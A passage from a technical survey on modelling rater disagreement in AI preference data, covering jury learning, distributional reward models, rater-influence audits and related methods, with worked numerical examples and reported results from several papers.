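This method would be fairly simple to apply to majority-vote labels if the same raters had judged every item. In most preference datasets they haven't, though a model that predicts each rater's vote could fill the gaps, as the counterfactual juries in the next section do. The method also needs a correct label, which contested comparisons lack. An auditor could instead count a panel as successful when it chooses response A. The index would then measure each rater's power to change the result, without requiring a judgment about who was right.

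The method needs a bigger change for reward models, because they are trained on pooled comparisons rather than on a vote for each item. A panel's value would have to be the score gap that a reward model learns from that panel's labels. The shortcut formula would no longer apply, and retraining for every panel is impossible. An auditor could retrain on a random sample of panels or estimate the results with influence functions, with some loss of accuracy. Raters who supply different numbers of comparisons are also a problem, because the method gives every member one vote and the paper describing it calls the extension to weighted votes non-trivial.

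### Raters who change during the job

All these methods treat a rater as one fixed participant, but the same person may judge differently after hours of reading about violence or abuse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes auditing for such changes and suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This hypothesis is not based on measurements of preference raters, and the evidence that the work can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation.

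In a simple model, if a fraction f of the comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by δ, the validating answer's share of the pooled choices rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47, and the fitted reward gap between the two answers rises from 0 to 0.12. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a fully trained policy would then give the validating answer 77 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

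Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift if they work under the same conditions. Shared conditions can also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

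An outsider could test whether a language model is unusually validating when users describe a crisis but not when they ask neutral questions. A positive result would show only a correlation, because the developer might have trained the model to respond that way on purpose. A stronger test would follow the same raters over time and check whether their choices shift as their exposure to distressing material grows. That test would need records of who labelled what and when, which developers and their vendors usually hold.

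## Jury learning

Jury learning lets a developer set a group's influence in advance by choosing whose judgments the model should follow, whereas audits estimate that influence after training. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built the method in *Jury Learning* (2022) to classify online comments as toxic or not, rather than to score a language model's answers. It relies on a model that predicts each rater's judgment separately, and researchers have since applied the same idea to reward models.

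### Twelve seats and a hundred juries

The developer fills twelve seats, the default size of a US jury, with descriptions of people. One seat might go to any Black rater and another to a conservative woman. For each new comment, the system then follows four steps:

1. Draw raters from the dataset at random to fit the twelve descriptions.
2. Predict the score that each of them would give the comment.
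3. Average the twelve scores to get the jury's verdict.
4. Repeat with new draws (100 in the main experiment) and return the median verdict.

If the labels are categories instead of scores, each jury decides by majority vote.

The raters in the study scored toxicity from 0 to 4, and a comment counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or more. Suppose five juries average 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. The verdict is the median, 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic. If the system overestimated one juror's score in the last jury by 3 points, correcting the mistake would lower that jury's average to 1.25 and leave the median unchanged. The median protects much less against an error that shifts most jurors' scores in the same direction. The developer also sees how the juries split, which here is three for toxic and two against.

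In the *Panacea* model of ordinary pooling, a rater's weight is their share of the data. In jury learning, it is their chance of being picked for the jury. If WebGPT's five most prolific raters had been in the dataset, the system would have been no more likely to pick one of them than anyone else who fitted the same description. Their one remaining advantage would have been that the system predicts a rater's judgments more accurately when it has more of their labels.

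Who fills the seats can also depend on the comment. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if the comment contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". Whoever writes these rules decides which group a comment concerns.

### Predicting someone who has not seen the comment

The dataset holds 107,620 social media comments with five labels each, from 17,280 raters. Most raters labelled only 20 comments, so the system must predict nearly every juror's score. Each rater also gave their gender, race, age, education and politics, and said whether they were a parent and whether religion was important to them.

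Gordon and colleagues treated the problem like recommending films, where a service predicts how one viewer will like something from that viewer's past ratings and those of similar people. The difference is that nobody has rated a new comment, so the system has to rely on its text. It combines three kinds of embedding, which are lists of numbers that the model learns:

- **Text:** BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, converts the comment into numbers, so that the system can relate it to comments the rater has already judged.
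- **Groups:** each demographic category has its own embedding, which draws on the labels of everyone in that category.
- **Rater:** each person has an embedding that captures how they differ from others in their groups.

A Deep and Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, takes all three as input. Its cross layers combine features explicitly, so the model can learn, for example, that a comment about religion affects devout raters differently. Its deep layers are an ordinary neural network that can find less obvious patterns. The network predicts the score that one rater would give one comment.

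The researchers trained the whole system for two passes through the data, then froze the language model, which overfits quickly, and trained the other parts for eight more passes. Each rater's embedding has 32 numbers, more than the 20 labels most raters supplied, so the system has to rely heavily on what it learns about other raters.

### How accurate the predictions are

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 24,545 labels for 5,000 comments that it had not seen in training. Its predictions differed from the raters' scores by 0.61 points on average. A pooled classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for all raters, had an average error of 0.90. A version of the system that knew the raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. Group information therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement over the pooled classifier.

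The pooled model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.62, so the gap nearly disappeared.

Some of the pooled model's error is unavoidable. If five raters score a comment 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4, the best single prediction is 1, which is still off by 1.4 points on average. The pooled model's error of 0.90 therefore reflects disagreement among raters as well as mistakes by the model. An error of 0.61 is also large when the cutoff between toxic and non-toxic is 1.

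Averaging over a jury makes the predictions more accurate. On 550 comments that ten people had labelled, the predicted average for those ten differed from the real average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model. If the system's errors about different jurors were independent, averaging ten of them would have reduced the single-juror error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual error of 0.27 suggests that the system tends to misjudge several jurors in the same direction, perhaps because it has misread the comment. In a simple model where every pair of errors is equally correlated, the error would not fall below about 0.2 however many jurors there were.

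### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

A counterfactual jury is the jury closest to the developer's choice that would have reached the opposite verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k holds, and s_k the score the system predicts for that group. The jury's verdict is

v = Σ p_k s_k / 12.

If the comment is currently non-toxic, the system looks for new whole numbers of seats, p*_k, that minimise

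Σ (p_k − p*_k)²,

on the condition that none is negative, they add up to 12 and the new verdict is above 1.

Suppose groups A, B and C have predicted scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.8, and hold 6, 4 and 2 seats. The scores add up to 10.4, so the verdict is 0.87 and the comment is non-toxic. To reverse it, the total must rise by more than 1.6. Moving a single seat adds at most 1.2, when the seat goes from A to C. Moving one seat each from A and B to C adds 2.2, which raises the verdict to 1.05. The counterfactual jury then has 5, 3 and 4 seats.

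Taking both seats from A would also have worked, but the program minimizes the sum of squared differences, which is 2² + 2² = 8 for that change and 1² + 1² + 2² = 6 for taking one from each. Squaring favors changes spread across groups, so the program does not always find the jury that moves the fewest seats. For example, moving three seats among six different groups also gives 6, so the program would select that over moving two seats from one group to another.

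This calculation comes close to measuring effective weight, because it shows how far the verdict moves when a seat passes from one group to another. Here, moving one seat from A to C changes the verdict by 0.1. But the original verdict was only 0.13 below the threshold, less than the average error of 0.27 for ten-person juries. In a case this close, the system could easily be wrong about which jury would reverse the verdict, or about the verdict itself.

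### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 content moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, and asked each to design a jury for an imaginary social network after reading sample comments. They analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out two because the moderators who designed them had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

The average jury had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. The dataset's raters were 74 per cent White, so non-White jurors held about nine of the average jury's twelve seats. That gives the average non-White rater almost nine times the weight of the average White rater. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments had targeted.

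The juries reversed the pooled classifier's decision on 13.6 per cent of comments. Raters had disagreed more about these comments, with 46.4 per cent of pairs of labels differing, compared with 37.2 per cent for the others.

The 13.6 per cent combines two effects. The moderators changed who was on the jury, but the researchers also replaced the pooled classifier with a more accurate model. A jury with the dataset's own mix of people would probably have reversed some decisions too, and the paper does not report how many. The study therefore shows that moderators would choose very different people from those in the dataset, but not how many decisions changed for that reason. The researchers also did not ask members of a real community whether the new decisions were better.

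Giving a small group much more weight can mean relying on very few people. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 5,002 raters from the same dataset, and only 23 identified as non-binary. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the requested jury seats because too few people in the dataset had the specified combination of traits. Their interface blocks such requests and prompts developers to collect more data.

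### Power passes to whoever fills the seats

A developer can choose the result by choosing the jurors. Gordon and colleagues accept this, saying that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They defend the method as a fairer procedure but don't claim that it guarantees fair outcomes. They recommend that organisations publish who is on their juries, by composition, and let the public try alternatives, so that people can object to a jury much as parties in a US court can object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds.

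The method doesn't make a developer do this. A platform could try many juries, keep one that gives the decisions it wants and present it as the voice of the community. The search for counterfactual juries would make this easier. The researchers also worry that platforms could use juries to avoid blame, and insist that an organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does. Still, a pooled classifier also has a jury, though nobody chose it, and the moderators who were given a choice picked very different ones.

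The comparison with a courtroom is loose in other respects. No single person picks a US jury, and real jurors discuss the case and can change one another's minds. Gordon and colleagues say they borrow only the idea of a voting group and a process for selecting it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the name "jury pluralism" for similar methods, because those methods only collect and combine preferences.

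A minority can also have seats on a jury without affecting its verdict. Suppose 90 per cent of one group's raters would call a comment toxic, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else, and each jury decides by majority vote, with seven votes needed for "toxic".

| Seats for the group | Juries that find the comment toxic | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | Not toxic |
| 5 | 30% | Not toxic |
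| 6 | 52% | Toxic |

The fifth seat does not change the decision but the sixth does, because taking the median of many juries amounts to a second majority vote. The developer can see that 30 per cent of juries disagreed, but only the decision affects the commenter.

The toxicity experiments averaged the jurors' scores instead, which can help a minority with strong views. If three jurors score a comment 4 and the other nine score it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although a majority vote would find it non-toxic by nine to three. A developer therefore has to choose a voting rule as well as the jurors.

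### What demographics can't predict

Filling jury seats by demographic group risks the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Jury learning partly avoids this because it selects jurors by demographics but also uses each juror's own labels to predict their judgments. The interface also shows where each juror falls within their group's range.

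Experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues support the decision to model individual raters. They started with a model that had a separate output for each rater, then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The added layers did not significantly improve predictions for any group, and the results were about the same with randomly assigned groups. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

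This is consistent with the improvement from 0.90 to 0.81 that Gordon and colleagues got from groups alone. They added group information to a model that had no information about the raters, while Orlikowski and colleagues added it to one that already had each rater's labels. Age and gender help somewhat in predicting a rater's labels when nothing else is known about that person, but seem to add little once the model has some of their labels.

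Demographic information may do little to help a model predict how new raters will label. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters, covering five tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness. Adding raters' age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people in the training data but made almost no difference for new people.

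The researchers found the largest improvement for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and no consistent improvement for raters who shared a common profile. The model had apparently used the traits to recognise individuals rather than to learn how groups judge. However, the paper cites a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and rater identifiers made them worse.

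These results affect how well a jury represents a group. When a developer gives three seats to older women, the system predicts the labels of three older women drawn at random from the dataset, who stand in for millions who never labelled anything. If people with the same profile differ widely, three of them are a poor guide to the rest. Repeating the draw 100 times helps to average out differences among the dataset's older women, but it cannot correct the result if those women are atypical of older women in general.

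Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which Gordon and colleagues had also used. Only 40 per cent of the toxicity raters overlapped between training and test, compared with 85 to 92 per cent in the other datasets, and rater embeddings don't help with raters who are absent from the training data.

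That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own method faced the same difficulty and did better. It sends each prediction through a few specialised sub-networks, chosen partly by the rater's demographics, which suggests that group information can help if the model is designed to use it. The methods performed similarly on toxicity when the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment, so checking only averages can miss how badly a system predicts individual jurors.

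### Juries made of reward models

To use a jury for preference data, a developer would predict which of two answers each juror prefers. In the college-aid example, 80 per cent of customers had high incomes, and the answer with grant information scored 1.39 below the alternative. If low-income students held six of the twelve seats and everyone voted as before, the jury would split evenly and the fitted gap would be zero. With seven seats, the answer with grant information would score log(7/5), or 0.34, above the alternative. If the developer trained the reward model on the majority verdict instead of the vote shares, the seventh seat would decide the label.

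*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes extending jury learning by giving each juror a function that scores any answer and combining the scores with a formula. One way to get these functions is to train a separate reward model for each juror. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) frames the same idea as giving a learning system one objective per person.

The *Roadmap* warns that learning each juror's preferences may take a lot of data. It suggests grouping people by traits such as nationality to reduce the amount needed, but this would bring back the assumption that members of a group judge alike. It also warns that jurors' scores may not be comparable, that majority rule can oppress minorities, and that adding up scores can give fanatics too much influence.

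In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) reduces the data needed by assuming that people differ along a few shared dimensions. Each juror's reward model is a weighted sum of the same basic reward functions, so adding a juror requires only a few new weights. When a user asks a question, a language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. The developer can replace jurors as a society's values change, without retraining the rest.

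Freedman demonstrated the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, representing their preferences as weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality, authority and purity. Reward models with weights fitted from simulated comparisons ranked 86 to 91 per cent of answer pairs the same way as the true weights did.

Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed juries most often chose one answer under plurality voting and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. They most often chose a different answer under the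 Borda count and the Copeland rule.

The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. Across 200 randomly drawn mixed juries using instant-runoff voting on marriage, the most frequent winner won only 41 per cent of the time. Freedman wrote the moral weights by hand, so the experiment shows how such a jury can behave but not what real people would choose. It also illustrates why the voting rule matters most when a jury is diverse, which is when a developer has most reason to use a jury.

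Tests on real preference data suggest that jurors would be hard to predict from their profiles. Raj checked whether six traits, including age, politics and region, explained the differences between raters in PEBS, the method that adjusts for how each PRISM rater uses the scale. Only the link between gender and how high a person's ratings were overall remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation. The personal adjustments worked better than a single adjustment for everyone once the method had five ratings from a person, but worse with about three. A shared reward model picked the preferred answer 64 per cent of the time for people it had not trained on.

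No juror model can reach 100 per cent accuracy, because people do not always make the same choice when asked again. If they pick their less preferred answer one time in five, as the repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only 80 per cent of single choices.

Some newer methods don't use rater profiles or identifiers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a set of reward functions, each representing a coherent viewpoint, from pooled comparisons. This avoids predicting people's views from their demographics, but a developer who doesn't know whose viewpoint each function represents can't reserve seats for a particular group.

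## Distributional preference models

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can represent disagreement only through the gap between two scores. If a developer trains it on every rater's label, the gap should be close to zero when raters split evenly between two answers and wide when they agree on which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that the gaps were instead about as wide when raters split as when they agreed. Distributional preference models address this problem by giving each answer a range of scores.

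### Similar gaps for split and agreed comparisons

Zhang and colleagues used the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four raters who also marked whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, including items its developers had dropped because raters disagreed widely. They called a comparison diverging if raters preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of comparisons diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 per cent did.

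They then read samples of these comparisons to work out why raters had disagreed. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, unclear prompts and taste in creative writing were also common. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed, played a part in 14 and 24 per cent respectively. Most of the disagreements therefore seem to reflect different preferences rather than missed mistakes, though more often about whether a reply was too long than about moral or political values.

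The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every label. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, so the minimum possible value is 50 per cent.

| Unseen comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
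| Raters agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Raters diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters diverged strongly | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| Raters agreed on a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

Training on every label made the reward models less confident about all comparisons, including those where raters agreed. In MultiPref, confidence was highest where raters disagreed most.

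A figure of 66 per cent isn't overconfident for a comparison that splits four raters three to one, but unanimous comparisons got almost the same figure when it should have been near 100 per cent. These reward models correctly predicted individual raters' choices only about 65 to 68 per cent of the time, so they may have learned too little to recognise which answers divide people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a narrow gap is a useful sign of divergence. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging comparison ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. The reward models trained on every label scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.40 on MultiPref, so its gaps tended to be wider where raters disagreed.

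An AI judge used in place of the reward model also failed to reflect disagreement among raters. Although it could declare a tie, it picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref comparisons where raters diverged and 73.1 per cent of those where they agreed. When raters had split over whether the assistant should comply with a risky request or refuse, the judge favoured complying 68 per cent of the time and refusing 18 per cent.

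### Two models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. The reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, meant to show how the answer's value varies between raters or labelling criteria. This variation differs from uncertainty due to scarce data, which shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons.

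Their mean-and-variance model gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a rater chooses A over B, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. If A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has 0.5 for both, the model predicts that A wins 60 per cent of the time. With standard deviations of 0.2 for both answers, the same means would make A win 96 per cent of the time.

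Their categorical model instead divides each answer's probability among ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. It predicts a comparison by drawing one score for each answer and counting a tie as half a win:

loss = −log Σ_i Σ_j p_A(i) p_B(j) w(i, j),

where w is 1 if A's score i is higher than B's score j, 0 if it is lower and 1/2 if they are equal. This model can represent an answer that most raters love and the rest hate, which a single bell curve cannot.

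To measure the effect of hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared from regression:

r² = variance of the answers' mean scores / (that variance + average variance within each answer's distribution).

If the means have a variance of 9 and the distribution for a typical answer has a variance of 1, r² is 0.9, so hidden context accounts for the remaining 10% of the variation.

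### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

The main experiment used Anthropic's assistant data, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompt usually revealed which standard applied, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The hidden context was the labelling objective, not the rater's identity, so the experiment did not test whether the method detects differences between people.

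For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the combined labels, which reflects the conflict between the two sets, but their values on the same data differed too much for any single r² to serve as a general warning threshold. A developer could compare datasets using one model, as the researchers did.

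They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A developer can rank answers by their mean scores or, more cautiously, by a low quantile. The 1 per cent quantile is the score that an answer falls below only 1 per cent of the time.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
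|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, because the article did well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. The refusal therefore scored higher at the low quantile.

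In the best result, the number of harmful choices fell from 47 with the ordinary reward model to 25. The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by mean score. An ordinary reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher only 3.7 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores.

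### The quantile decides who has a veto

Suppose reply A is worth +1 to 90 per cent of raters and −3 to the other 10 per cent, while reply B is worth 0.2 to everyone. The winner depends on how the developer summarises A's distribution.

| Ranking method | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.2 | 0 | A |
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| 20% quantile | 1 | 0.2 | A |
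| 5% quantile | −3 | 0.2 | B |

At the 5 per cent quantile, a tenth of the raters hold a veto. They can make A lose by valuing it at 0.1, whereas under the average they would have to value it below −7. If they made up only 4 per cent of raters, their values would fall below the 5 per cent quantile and A would win. The developer's choice of quantile therefore determines how large a group must be to block an answer, and at the median it must be a majority.

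A group can use this veto to block an answer but not to promote one. In the college-aid example, most students slightly dislike seeing the grant information. If leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone, including it scores below 0 at the 5 per cent quantile and so loses, as it did under ordinary RLHF. A low quantile therefore tends to favour replies that nobody minds, such as a polite refusal.

The mean-and-variance model can also penalise a reply because a few people love it. Suppose reply C is worth 4.2 to a tenth of raters and 0.2 to everyone else. Its average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 1.2, the same as A's. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation has a 5 per cent quantile of −1.4, so C would lose to B even though no rater prefers B.

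Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, don't assume that scores follow a bell curve. Their network turns random noise into a possible score for an answer, and repeating this many times produces a sample of scores that can have several peaks. When the researchers compared these samples with repeated human ratings, the samples tended to have more peaks for answers that people disagreed about more. Training on comparisons alone is harder because they contain no scores for the network to imitate, so the researchers used artificial targets of 0.5 for each chosen answer and −0.5 for each rejected one. With these targets, several peaks could show that similar answers sometimes win and sometimes lose, but not how much anyone likes them.

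None of these distributions shows which raters are at the low end. Two replies can have identical distributions even when different groups dislike them. Over 100 prompts, the same tenth of raters might hate the reply every time, or ten groups might each hate it on ten prompts, and the predicted distributions would look the same. Jury learning can tell these cases apart because it predicts each rater's judgments.

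### Comparisons may not reveal the spread

Different combinations of means and spreads can produce the same vote share but different winners at the 5 per cent quantile. If A wins 60 per cent of the time, its mean must exceed B's by about a quarter of the combined standard deviation. Suppose A's mean is 0.25 and B's is 0. If A has a standard deviation of 1 and everyone agrees about B, A wins the vote 60–40 but B wins at the 5 per cent quantile. If B has the standard deviation of 1 and everyone agrees about A, the vote is still 60–40, but A wins at that quantile.

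Four answers to the same prompt give six pairwise vote shares, enough in principle to estimate the answers' relative means and spreads. With only two answers, which is common, the reward model has to infer the spread from similar examples elsewhere in the data.

The models also miss disagreements that affect both answers equally, because they draw A's score and B's score independently. Suppose half the raters value A at 10 and B at 9, while the other half value A at 1 and B at 0. Everyone chooses A, so the comparisons don't show how differently the two halves value the answers.

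Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Neither change affects r² or the order of the quantiles, but the size of a spread has no meaning by itself. They fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, one recording whether it passes a low threshold and the other whether it passes a high one.

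Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of raters put an answer above the first while 50 per cent put it above the second. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 per cent put the answer above 0 and the other figure stayed the same, the standard deviation would be 2. The method improved reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. But in some experiments the threshold labels came from another reward model's single score for each answer, which cannot show how much people disagree about it.

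Vote counts also can't separate error from a real difference in values, as with HateXplain, but asking the same rater again helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possible source of a split vote, that raters see no difference but have to choose. They prove that

persistent disagreement = 2 × (how often different raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with themselves),

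on a scale from 0 to 1. If two different raters disagree half the time and a rater asked twice gives different answers a fifth of the time, the result is 0.6. Letting raters abstain would then show how many have no preference.

A 90–10 vote for A could mean that a tenth of raters hate it, or that all raters prefer it but click the wrong button one time in ten. A distributional model might give A a low tail in both cases, and choosing by a low quantile would then let careless clicks veto A.

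Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on simulated data. Their guarantees require about 15,000 pairs of repeated labels to classify a single comparison correctly with 95 per cent confidence when its values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. This bound is conservative, and a reward model could pool information from similar comparisons, but real datasets rarely have more than five labels per comparison.

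Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for raters who each follow a Bradley-Terry model. They prove that a broad class of methods, including most that fit a model by minimising a loss, cannot reliably estimate the spread from anonymous data. Pairs of labels from the same rater are enough for an approximate estimate.

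Repeated labels still may not reveal which answer has the higher average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* shows that for any fixed number of repeats per user, two populations can produce identical patterns of choices even though the answer that is better on average differs between them.

Shirali and colleagues show that the average preference can be recovered if every type of rater judges every comparison, but the method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type values A over B by 3 and another values B over A by 1. Both choose A 25.6 per cent of the time and both choose B 3.5 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies is 2, and dividing by the number of types gives A's true average lead of 1. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably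 finds the policy with the best average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type allows those comparisons to be used.

### Learning from the strength of preferences

Zhang and colleagues' proposed fix keeps the mean-and-variance model but trains it to predict the full set of labels on each comparison. These labels include ties and whether a preference was slight or significant, which a plain choice between A and B leaves out. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

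These fixed cut-offs make the spread easier to learn. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 24 per cent of raters will significantly prefer A and 8 per cent will significantly prefer B. If both are 0.3, those predicted shares fall to about 1 per cent and almost zero, and nearly everyone else calls a tie or slightly prefers A. The researchers also let the two scores move together during training when many raters call the answers equal.

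| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Original mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-variance loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

On MultiPref, the model trained with the original loss predicted which answer raters preferred barely better than chance. The model trained with the new loss matched ordinary reward models on accuracy and was better at identifying comparisons on which raters diverged. Its AUROC of 0.62 is still modest, because it would rank a comparison raters agreed on as more divisive than one on which they diverged 38 per cent of the time. The model could help a developer decide which comparisons to buy more labels for, but it is too unreliable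 to establish that a particular comparison is contested.

Zhang and colleagues used the model in the bottom row to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. Among the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, they found 21 on which some answers complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer on all 21.

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the predicted variances clustered in the middle and were too low for the items that divided people most. If a reward model had the same weakness, choosing by a low quantile of its predicted rewards would protect dissenters least on the most divisive answers.

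### Scaling the margin by disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but tell the reward model how much people are likely to disagree. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each comparison ten times and turned its votes into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The human label still determines which answer should score higher, and the loss becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m). When the two scores are equal, the gradient pushing them apart has a magnitude of 0.73 with a margin of 1, compared with 0.5 with no margin. The reward model therefore learns wider score gaps where the ten votes agreed.

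The method does not give dissenters more weight. If a developer trained on all ten votes from a panel that split 9–1, the fitted gap would be 2.20 without the margin and 2.91 with it. For a 6–4 split, the gap would rise from 0.41 to 0.45. The margin separates agreed comparisons from contested ones mainly by widening the majority's lead on the agreed ones.

Padmakumar and colleagues measured how closely the reward model's predictions tracked estimates of public preference on 150 test comparisons. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The gain was largest on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but each dataset contributed only 25 comparisons, and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets.

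The estimates came from three people who guessed how many out of ten others would prefer each answer, so the test measured agreement with their guesses rather than with an actual vote. The training votes may not reflect human disagreement well either. Ten samples from one language model vary because of random sampling, and any view that rarely appears in the model's output will be missing from all ten.

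### Policies that reproduce the split

Even a reward model that predicts disagreement perfectly doesn't determine what the policy should do about it. One option is distributional alignment, which trains the policy to give each answer as often as people choose it.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this without a reward model. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B on OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew survey questions, using a loss that is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches the share of respondents who chose it. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Adjusting a single setting that controls the original model's randomness reduced the distance only to 0.17.

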